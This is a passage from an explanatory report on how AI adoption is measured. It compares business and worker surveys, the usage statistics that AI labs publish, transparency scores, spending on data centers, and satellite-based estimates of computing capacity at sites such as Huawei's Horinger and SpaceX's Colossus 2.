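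That still leaves 22 points between 32 and 54, and the published figures don't show exactly how much each remaining cause contributes. One cause is who fills in the form. The Census questionnaire may reach a junior employee who doesn't know what the marketing department uses, and in late 2025 about 10 or 11 percent of respondents answered "do not know". Even if all their firms used AI, the gap would shrink by only about half. Executives know more about the company as a whole, but some may feel pressure to say they are using AI to become more efficient. Allen raises this possibility and notes that they may instead have felt pressure to say they weren't using AI when chatbots were new and companies were worried about security.

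Measured rates of AI use also depend on the period covered. The Census question covers two weeks, Ramp's index covers a month, and the basic question in the Real-Time Population Survey has no time limit. In that survey, 41 percent of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their jobs, but 35 percent had done so in the past week. Business surveys could show a similar difference if some firms use AI only occasionally.

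Asking workers instead of firms changes the result again. If three people at a company of 1,000 use a chatbot, an employment-weighted survey of firms counts all 1,000 as working for a company that uses AI, while a survey of workers counts only the three. Allen therefore treats the executive survey as an upper bound on access to AI at work and expects its figure to be higher than the 41 percent reported by workers.

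Some samples are too unusual for this kind of weighting to fix. Ramp's customers chose to buy spending-management software and may also be quicker than other firms to buy AI. In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 survey, which Benaich also examines, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly use AI in at least one business function, but more than a third worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. The survey is also a poor way to track future growth because the share of respondents reporting AI use is already close to 100 percent.

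### The figures for late 2026

The Bureau estimates that 24.6 percent of US businesses used AI between September 21 and October 4, 2026, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025. Both figures appear in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of the survey. The wording of the survey question didn't change between those dates, so a new question can't explain the 7.3-point rise. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate rose from around 30 percent in February to around 40 percent in October.

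Businesses underestimated this growth. In U.S. Census Bureau surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months. By October, more than 23 percent were using it. If that share keeps rising by about two-thirds of a percentage point a month, it will reach the official's threshold of 30 percent around June 2027, so "yes" is the likelier answer.

Short-term changes in the series are less reliable. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. In Willison's version of the chart, the rate for the biggest firms fell from about 14 percent in July to 12 percent in August. A year later, the figures show no sign of a lasting decline, though they can't be compared directly because the wording changed.

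Ramp's index rose from 26 percent in January 2025 to 48 percent in February 2026 and 55.9 percent in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as "more than half of all businesses", which is true only of the businesses in Ramp's data. In the Census survey for almost the same period, fewer than a quarter of businesses said they used AI, paid or free.

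In September 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though some still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The Census question changed again on October 19. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains in brackets that the term used to be artificial intelligence.

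In the following weeks, 13.9 percent of businesses said they didn't know whether they used AI, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). That is about three percentage points higher than at the end of 2025, but nobody has established that the new name is the reason. The Bureau also changed the examples in the question at the same time, from technical ones, such as machine learning and natural language processing, to everyday uses, such as writing marketing material, coding and setting prices. The new name might confuse a manager who still recognizes the examples, so the two changes could push the adoption rate in opposite directions. To separate their effects, the Bureau would have to give different versions of the question to random groups of businesses.

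The new wording also makes the question hard to resolve, because the question accepts only estimates based on a survey item about "AI", and the Bureau no longer uses that item. Someone reading the rules strictly would annul the question, but someone could also reasonably argue that "SI (formerly referred to as AI)" means the same thing and resolve it as usual. A new version of the question should accept an estimate if the Bureau asks about AI under any name, in any business function, over the previous two weeks. That rule would allow a change of name or examples but exclude another change of scope like the one in 2025.

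### What a yes or no leaves out

Some people use AI without knowing it. A warehouse manager may rely on stock-control software that predicts demand with machine learning and still answer no when a survey asks about AI use, because the software company never mentioned AI. As more companies add AI to ordinary programs, surveys could miss a growing share of its use. Ramp's spending data may miss it too, if the customer pays for an accounting package rather than an AI product.

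Some workers use AI without telling their employers. Early surveys of generative AI at work found a good deal of use that managers or IT departments hadn't approved or didn't know about. A firm can therefore honestly say it doesn't use AI while its employees say they do. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the gap between surveys of firms and surveys of workers, given how many executives now report that their firms use AI.

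The biggest omission from counts of AI users is how much they use it. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 12 percent of workers used generative AI at work daily, less than a third of all those who used it at work. A separate survey by Hartley and colleagues found the same share of daily users. In December 2025, 36 percent of workers in that survey used generative AI, and a third of them did so daily. Gallup's figure for daily use in mid-2025 was 8 percent.

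The hours of use are also modest. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but their use averaged 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Among the American respondents, 35 percent used it for up to an hour a week and 29 percent for between one and five hours. Executives may not be typical, since a programmer could run an AI agent all day. For workers in general, Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI saved time equal to 1.4 percent of all work hours in late 2024. That estimate depends on people judging how long a task would have taken without AI, which is harder than remembering whether they used it. It is also two years old, and the tools have improved a lot since then.

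Evidence about tasks is more limited. The best official source is the AI supplement to the Census Bureau's business survey, which ran from November 17, 2025, to February 8, 2026 (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). Goldschlag reports that 44 percent of the firms using AI said it helped workers with their tasks, while 10 percent used it to replace tasks. Of the firms that replaced tasks, 71 percent said they replaced a small number.

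The Culled Criterion cites what appears to be a revised version of the same Census paper and gives 66 percent instead of 44 for firms where AI helps workers. The two figures may use different definitions. Either way, a question about tasks should name the version of the paper and the exact survey item that will be used to answer it.

These surveys don't measure the share of tasks that AI performs. A firm that replaced a "small number" of tasks might have automated two rare chores or one task that somebody used to do all day. The surveys do agree that by early 2026 many people had started using AI at work and most of them used it lightly. Federal Reserve economists reached the same view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), an analysis they mostly finished in June 2026. They found that adoption was growing rapidly, though most firms used AI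 lightly or not at all.

### Comparing countries

International comparisons have all the same problems, and weighting alone can make one country appear to lead. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms across their four countries used AI, compared with the 78 percent often quoted for the US. The 78 percent is weighted by employment, and without that weighting the US figure is also 69 percent, so the apparent US lead might disappear if the survey treated every country's firms in the same way.

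Britain also has an official survey. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, published by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in October 2026, covers the share of firms that use AI, the percentage of staff who use it, how often they use it and what firms spend on it. The regular American question covers only the share of firms, so the British survey is better suited to questions about how heavily firms use AI. The two headline rates may not be comparable if only one survey includes the smallest firms or if the surveys ask about different periods.

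Germany is the only European Union country in the executive survey, and its results can't represent the other 26. The survey doesn't cover China. McKinsey's survey covers 97 countries, but its headline figure combines them all and gives larger economies more weight, so it doesn't show adoption in any one country. Measuring adoption in China requires a Chinese source, which is comparable with an American figure only if both count firms or both count individual users.

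### Which source to use

Readers can avoid most of these mistakes by deciding which group the percentage should describe, then choosing a source that samples exactly that group. The official wanted a percentage of US firms, so the Census survey was the right choice, even though its rate is far lower than the others. For someone planning courses for individual workers, the Real-Time Population Survey is the better choice.

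| Percent of what? | Source | A recent figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US businesses that use AI | Census Bureau business survey | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| US workers who use generative AI on the job | Real-Time Population Survey | 41%, November 2025 |
| US workforce at firms that use AI | Atlanta Fed executive survey | 78%, or 54% for language models, November 2025 |
| Ramp's customers that pay for AI | Ramp index | 55.9%, September 2026 |

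The dates of these figures also matter. The 41 percent figure for workers had risen by almost ten points in a year, so by late 2026 the true figure could well be around half. Ramp updates its data, so a question that depends on its index should specify both the month the figure describes and the date someone will read it.

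## Judging the usage data that AI companies publish

Surveys can establish how many people and firms use AI, but they give only a rough idea of what people use it for. The labs have a record of every request. Since early 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published statistics based on these records, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside researchers study the data too. Outsiders can't check the results against the original conversations, so they need to know how the labs turn conversations into statistics.

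### From conversations to percentages

The lab starts by taking a sample, which can mislead if it covers only a short period, because some weeks are unusual. For each early edition of its Economic Index, a series about the use of its Claude models, Anthropic took conversations from about a week. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled every day and found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have greatly overstated how often people ask Claude about tax.

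OpenAI corrects for a smaller problem. Its logging system has changed over time, so some days could supply too many of the sampled messages. OpenAI weights the sample so that each day counts in proportion to its real traffic. No weight is above 1.5, and the correction makes little difference.

A model then labels the conversations, so the lab's staff don't have to read them. OpenAI strips out personal information and runs automated classifiers on the remaining text. Anthropic uses a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed list of questions, such as what task the user is working on. The tool tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups similar answers to open-ended questions into clusters, and Claude writes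 a short description of each cluster. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and researchers see only the descriptions and the counts.

The results depend heavily on the wording of the questions. If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when the conversation contains no evidence for it. Anthropic's example is a question about users' attitudes to running. Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is sedentary. Similarly, if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't offer "nothing" as an answer, they will find problems in every conversation. The instructions for writing cluster descriptions also encourage Claude to name harmful behavior clearly, and Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes overstate it. These mistakes are hard to catch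 when nobody can read the conversations.

To connect usage with the economy, Anthropic matches each conversation to a task from an official US list of what people do in each occupation. The user may have a different occupation from the one the task is listed under. If a shopkeeper asks Claude to check a lease, the conversation counts toward legal work because lawyers typically do that task. Anthropic's own survey of its users found a large gap between occupations and tasks. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for other things, but managers may also have been keener to answer the survey.

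*Working with AI* (Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of 200,000 conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot in 2024, labels what the user was trying to do separately from what the AI did. When someone asks how to print a document, the user is trying to operate office equipment, while the AI is doing the work of a trainer. A study that recorded only one of these could link the conversation to either an office clerk's job or a trainer's, depending on which it recorded.

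Anthropic also labels conversations as automation or augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task, such as a translation, with little or no further input, or only asks Claude to revise its work, for example to make an email more casual. Augmentation includes learning about a subject or developing a draft with Claude.

Anthropic's "automation" and "augmentation" labels describe only what happened in the conversation, and they don't predict what will happen to jobs. A translator might paste in a document, get a translation and spend the afternoon correcting it in another program. Anthropic would label that conversation as automation. A business owner might learn enough about bookkeeping from a long, collaborative chat to stop paying a bookkeeper, and Anthropic would label that chat as augmentation.

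The product people use also affects the label. In Anthropic's chat app and Cowork, its agent for office work, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its agent for programmers, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. The share of use labeled automation could therefore rise just because people moved to Claude Code from the other products.

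### The main releases

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa et al., 2025), the first paper in Anthropic's series, analyzed more than four million conversations. Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of all use, and the split between augmentation and automation was 57 to 43 percent. In about 36 percent of occupations, AI was used for at least a quarter of the tasks. This means that conversations matching those tasks appeared in Claude's records. A few enthusiasts could be responsible for many of those conversations, so the figure doesn't show that 36 percent of workers used AI this way.

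Later editions added new measures. The January 2026 edition, based on conversations from November 2025, covered how complex tasks were, how much autonomy Claude had and how often it succeeded. The March edition used a million conversations from February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, and included business traffic. The June edition classified what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common result, at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent.

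For the June edition, Anthropic also linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to their answers in a survey. On average, they said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic had observed Claude doing in their occupations. Logs from one lab can easily miss work that people do with other tools or haven't yet tried giving to AI. But the respondents poorly represent workers in general. About 30 percent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US workers. Only 12 percent were women, and Anthropic had excluded infrequent users.

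OpenAI's counterpart began with *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a working paper co-written by David Deming, one of the economists behind the Real-Time Population Survey. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's First Study On ChatGPT Usage*, it was the first paper of its kind written with direct access to the company's user data. It covered roughly 1.5 million conversations, according to *OpenAI Signals*, a guide to the data by the market research firm MFour. DESIblitz reported that users were asking questions or seeking advice in about 49 percent of requests, and that more than 70 percent of use was unrelated to work.

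OpenAI has since turned this into a regular series called Signals. The edition described in *Signals individual data* (2026) came out on October 26 and covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It breaks them down by topic, by whether they relate to work, and by the user's age, if given. *From asking to doing* (2026) added figures for individual countries in August.

Claude and ChatGPT users behave quite differently. Personal use made up about 35 percent of conversations in Claude's chat app and Cowork on weekdays in spring 2026, and just under half at weekends. ChatGPT's non-work share was much higher in 2025, though the figures aren't fully comparable because Anthropic counts coursework separately. Headlines about how people use AI should therefore specify which company's users the data covers.

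### What to check before using a company's figures

The table applies six checks to the two main series.

| Check | Anthropic Economic Index, June 2026 | OpenAI Signals, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which products? | Chat, Cowork and direct API traffic, with some results for Claude Code | ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, without the coding agent Codex |
| Totals or shares? | Mostly shares | Shares, and ranks for countries |
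| Business customers? | Partly, through the API | No, they have a separate series |
| Have the methods or categories changed? | Yes, with daily sampling and a new classifier | Possibly, so note the version (3.0) |
| Who can rerun the analysis? | Anthropic, from the conversations; others, from the published figures | OpenAI, from the messages; others, from the published figures |
| Could it stop? | Yes | Yes |

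Which products the data covers matters because people move between them. If programmers switched from ChatGPT to Codex, coding's share of ChatGPT messages would fall even if people were using OpenAI's models for far more coding than before. OpenAI warns that leaving out Codex and business accounts probably makes business and technical uses look less common than they are. Anthropic's figures include companies that connect their software directly to Claude through its API, but not companies that reach Claude through another firm's cloud service.

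The lack of totals causes more mistakes. Take a result in the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which compares samples taken between December 2024 and August 2025. The share of conversations about tasks in the life, physical and social sciences rose from 6 to 7 percent. Anthropic didn't publish the number of conversations behind those shares, so suppose it was 100 million in the first period and 80 million in the last:

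- First period: 6 percent of 100 million is 6 million science conversations.
- Last period: 7 percent of 80 million is 5.6 million.

Scientific use would have fallen by 400,000 conversations even though its share rose. When a share rises from 6 to 7 percent, the number of conversations still falls if total use drops by more than a seventh. In reality, Claude's total use almost certainly grew, so scientific use probably did too, but we can't tell that from the shares alone. Rounding adds more doubt, since a change from 6.4 to 6.6 percent would also appear as a change from 6 to 7.

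Chatterji and colleagues published totals as well as shares for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work-related messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but their share of all messages fell from 47 to 27 percent because other use grew even faster. Someone who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that people were giving up on ChatGPT at work.

OpenAI's 2026 releases are harder to interpret because they report relative growth and changes in rank. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) plots weekly users in each region relative to July 2023 and reports that use grew fastest in Africa and Asia. But a region that went from 1 million users to 10 million would have grown tenfold and gained 9 million, while one that went from 20 million to 60 million would have only tripled but gained 40 million. In August OpenAI described the adoption gap between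 countries as closing and illustrated this with changes in their ranks, with Peru among the countries that rose most. A country can overtake its neighbors while falling further behind the leader, so a better rank doesn't show that the gap has narrowed.

According to *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), anyone can download the Signals data and reuse them under an open license. Outsiders can check OpenAI's arithmetic, draw new charts and compare the figures with a survey, but they can't check whether a message that OpenAI labeled as writing was really about coding. The prompts for the 2025 study are public, and cipherself, a programmer who collected them, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini classified the messages. A researcher could run those prompts on a public set of conversations and count the errors. That would be a useful test, but the error rate on ChatGPT messages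 could be higher or lower.

Neither company has to continue its series. Anthropic published editions of the Economic Index in January, March and June 2026, but in mid-November its dashboard still listed the last update as June 26. Anthropic did release other usage data on November 5, in a study of how people use Claude for research based on 207,049 sessions (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*), but that doesn't help a forecaster whose question depends on the next value of a measure from the June edition. A question based on company data therefore needs a fallback as much as one based on a survey does.

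### How companies compare on transparency

Many AI companies publish much less about usage than this. Readers can compare them using the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led by Stanford researchers has compiled since 2023. A company gets one point for each of the index's 100 indicators on which it discloses enough information. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on their flagship models.

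Seven of the companies submitted reports about themselves. The team gathered public information on the other six, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

Five indicators cover usage data, including how much people use the model, what they use it for and where they are. Seven cover impact, including the number of users of the main products built on the model, the split between consumers and businesses, the largest government contracts and any assessment of the model's benefits. On average, companies earned 25 percent of the points for usage data and 29 percent for impact.

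| Company | Usage data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) | All indicators (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 4 | 6 | 95 |
| Writer | 5 | 6 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 | 46 |
| Google | 0 | 2 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 35 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 14 |

A company can get full marks for usage data on the index without publishing how much people use its models. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, did so because the index gives a company the point if it explains that it doesn't have the information and names whoever does. IBM and Writer both disclosed that they lack data from the businesses that deploy their models, which is honest and useful to know. But Wan and colleagues found that no company provides detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model.

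OpenAI got its one point for usage data for its policy on keeping and deleting users' data, not for any statistics about use. The scoring also predates most of Signals. The country figures might improve OpenAI's score in a future edition, but the indicator on geography covers all use of a model, and Signals leaves out business accounts and Codex.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a decline in transparency, and some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. However, the team also replaced or revised all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter. The 2025 edition also added companies that had never submitted a report, such as xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place. The 17-point fall therefore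 reflects changes in the indicators and in the companies scored, as well as changes in what companies disclose, much as the Census Bureau's new wording affected its adoption rate.

Comparisons within one edition are safer. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. Scores ranged from 14 to 95, which also makes it hard to argue that competition or the law prevents disclosure in general. The largest labs may have more to lose, though, since IBM's model cost only about $10 million to build and its details are worth less to a rival.

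### Letting researchers in

A few researchers can now go beyond the published figures. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot with three groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude. Otherwise the groups were free to publish their results, including any that embarrassed the company.

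The Stanford group used this freedom to test an idea from earlier research, that people mostly give AI tasks with little at stake. It found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. The logs are better evidence here than surveys, because people may not remember or admit how much they rely on a chatbot for legal or financial questions, but only as long as Claude can correctly identify consequential work.

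METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared that with the time the user actually spent. Claude's estimates correlated with real completion times from an earlier study of developers, which is encouraging. But estimates can correlate perfectly with real times and still all be twice as high, in which case METR would overstate the time saved in every session. The comparison between old and new models might still hold.

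OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange, which began in June 2026, is larger and focuses on economics. In its call for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offered each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved usage data under a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers would design and carry out their own analysis without ever seeing conversations. They would share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate publication with the company. OpenAI lists 14 researchers or teams in the first group.

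OpenAI chose the projects, partly by how well each proposal fitted its own team's priorities. Those priorities include tough questions, such as which workers AI displaces, who fails to benefit and whether AI makes markets more concentrated. The first group of researchers also includes the economist Anders Humlum, whose earlier research in Denmark found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or working hours. So there is little sign that OpenAI picked only people likely to praise its products. But rejected researchers have no other way to get the same data, and outsiders can't tell which proposals OpenAI turned down.

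OpenAI's terms for publishing are vaguer than Anthropic's. OpenAI reviews papers for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A company could use that last phrase to ask for an extra paragraph or to delay an unwelcome paper for months. OpenAI describes the terms in the call as preliminary, so the signed agreements may be clearer.

Anthropic also made choices that limit what its pilot can show. It picked groups it already knew and trusted, which is understandable for a trial but doesn't test whether it would give a hostile critic access. It excluded business accounts and API customers. For METR's study, it used only data from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on it, and programmers with valuable private code may be less likely to agree. The results therefore can't establish how companies use Claude, even though much of the effect on jobs would appear in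 companies.

Redactions are a smaller worry. Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the clusters in each study, covering no more than 4.3 percent of conversations, and told the researchers why. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. Even if every redacted conversation had involved consequential work, Stanford's "over half" would change by only a few points. But a study of rare events, such as people getting around Claude's safeguards, could lose most of its evidence, because Anthropic removes descriptions of those methods.

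Anthropic published the data that the three groups received, so other researchers can challenge the groups' interpretations but not Claude's labels. The 14 projects in OpenAI's program are public and were supposed to take between two and twelve months, so by late 2027 outsiders will at least be able to count how many have produced a paper. If several haven't, it would be worth asking the researchers why, since projects also fail for ordinary reasons, such as data that turn out to be unsuitable.

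## Estimating data centers, computing power and revenue

A lab can't hide the data centers where its models run. They need permits, power stations and rows of cooling fans, and much of the money for them comes from companies that have to report their spending to investors. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about these sites and the spending on them, but they have more trouble finding out how much computing power a site has, what a lab does with it and how much the lab earns.

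### Three spending series

In a July 2026 Federal Reserve note, Soto and colleagues use three public series to follow the construction boom. The figures below come from their data file.

| Series | Latest figure | A year earlier | Wrongly includes | Leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending by big technology companies | $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 | $79 billion | Warehouses and other property unrelated to AI | Data centers the companies lease |
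| Private construction of US data centers | $59 billion a year, May 2026 | $48 billion | Data centers for ordinary computing | The servers inside |
| US business investment in computers and related equipment | $384 billion a year, first quarter of 2026 | $223 billion | Office computers | The buildings |

The capital spending total covers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and some smaller spenders, including Oracle and CoreWeave. It almost doubled in a year, and AI is the obvious reason, but the level is hard to interpret because Amazon, the biggest spender, also builds warehouses. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the property and equipment on Amazon's books. Those books include warehouses built years ago, so computing's share of the $44 billion Amazon spent in early 2026 could be much higher.

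Leasing makes the total too low. If Microsoft rents a data center from a private developer, the construction cost doesn't appear in Microsoft's capital spending. Soto and colleagues warn that the total could increasingly understate AI investment as big companies lease more.

The Census Bureau's construction series is an early sign of demand for computing, because companies put up the building before they fill it with servers. But the series leaves out the servers, which make up most of a data center's value. The bureau reports it at an annual rate, so the $59 billion for May means that builders did about $5 billion of work that month. The comparable annual rate for capital spending is four times the quarterly $156 billion, or $624 billion.

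The equipment series in the national accounts covers both the servers and ordinary office computers. One way to separate them is to assume that spending would have followed its pre-2023 path without AI, and to count everything above that path as AI. Investment averaged an annual rate of about $160 billion in 2022. If we assume it would have stayed at that level, AI accounts for $224 billion of the $384 billion. If we assume it would have grown by 5 percent a year, AI accounts for about $193 billion. Nobody can observe what spending would have been without AI, and the choice of assumption matters more each year.

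Adding the three series together would count many servers twice, since a server that Amazon buys for a US data center appears in both Amazon's capital spending and the national accounts. Each series works well for forecasting questions about that series. One such question is whether the Bureau's construction figure for December 2027 will be above $70 billion a year, as long as the question specifies whether the first estimate or a later revision counts. For a question about "AI investment", someone would have to decide what to include.

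### AI's contribution to economic growth

Estimates of how much the construction boom adds to economic growth depend heavily on imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, the purchase adds nothing to US GDP. It raises US investment by $1 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports.

Soto and colleagues start with investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment. They calculate each category's contribution to annualized growth in percentage points, approximately as follows:

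> contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × real growth in the quarter × 100

If computer equipment made up 1.2 percent of GDP and grew by 10 percent in a quarter, it would contribute 0.012 × 4 × 0.10 × 100, or 0.48 percentage points, to annualized GDP growth. The full formula has a second term because annual growth compounds, but the term makes almost no difference for a category this small.

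They then add the contribution of net exports of computers and parts, which is usually negative. The national accounts don't separate imported computers that businesses buy as investment from those that consumers buy. The economists therefore multiply computer imports by the share of capital goods in total imports of capital and consumer goods, and adjust exports the same way. If the US imported $60 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer goods, they would count 60 percent of computer imports.

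The table adds up the categories in their data.

| Quarter | Investment | Net exports | Total | Total without software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 Q1 | 0.99 | −0.49 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.43 | −0.01 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 2026 Q1 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

In the last quarter of 2025, imports offset about four-fifths of the contribution from investment. An estimate that ignored imports would have put AI's contribution at 0.75 points instead of 0.14.

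Including software makes at least as much difference. Businesses buy plenty of software unrelated to AI, but leaving out all software would exclude AI spending too. The category for power facilities includes electrical work for ordinary factories. Soto and colleagues leave out communication equipment because it includes mobile phones and broadcasting gear, so they also miss the networking equipment inside data centers. There is no agreed way to identify AI investment in these accounts, so two careful economists could reach quite different figures for the same quarter.

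### Estimating a site's power

Spending totals don't show where the computers are or how powerful they are, so researchers look at individual sites. Epoch AI searches news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that an AI data center differs from a warehouse by its large outdoor cooling units, row of backup generators and nearby electrical substation.

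The cooling units are especially useful because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of unit in a high-resolution image, count the units and measure features such as the fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the heat that each unit can remove. From this they calculate IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment:

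> IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The researchers usually calculate a facility's total power by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

At a Google data center in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

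Researchers can check their estimates of a site's capacity against permits and power equipment. A site normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and the application often lists their number and capacity. But companies sometimes install much less backup power than the site needs, so researchers can't determine the site's capacity from the permit alone. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts per building after six sources gave figures between 139 and 190.

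Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where other estimates were available, its cooling model gave results between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so it may be less accurate at new sites.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its model to companies. Epoch AI's formulas are public, but the Federation points out that they don't show how to read the images, so a second team could buy the same picture and disagree about what the fans are.

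A list of known sites can't give a world total. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Small sites are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside.

### Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye used these methods in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* to compare one of China's largest AI data centers with the world's largest by computing capacity. Huawei owns the Chinese site, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The other is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee.

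Four apparently finished buildings at Horinger had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. By August, satellite images showed cooling fans turning at three of them, and water vapor above a cooling tower at one of those three. The fourth building was not yet running.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the power in use at 170 megawatts. The three working buildings have room for about 224 megawatts, but Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are full, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone.

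The next step is to divide the power by what each chip needs. With its share of the server, the network and other equipment, a chip at Horinger uses about 1.5 kilowatts in Epoch AI's estimate:

> 170,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts per chip = about 113,000 chips

Nobody saw the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred the likely types from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that there were 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

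To compare different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated performance. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, so the 105,000 newer chips equal about 80,000 H100s. The older ones bring the total to 81,000.

An error in the power estimate causes a proportional error in the estimate of computing capacity. If the estimate of 170 megawatts could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true power could be anywhere from 121 to 238 megawatts, and the capacity from 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents. The power per chip is also uncertain, say by a factor of 1.2. If both errors shifted the result in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of 1.68, but independent errors often partly cancel. Combining them in the usual way, by adding the squares of their logarithms, gives a factor of about 1.47. Uncertainty about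 which chips are there and how full the racks are widens the range further. Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

The figure for Colossus 2 is more reliable because SpaceX published chip counts in its IPO filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses three batches from that filing: 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, 110,000 GB300s and at least 220,000 more GB300s. Each processor has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the 440,000 processors are equivalent to 1,112,000 H100s.

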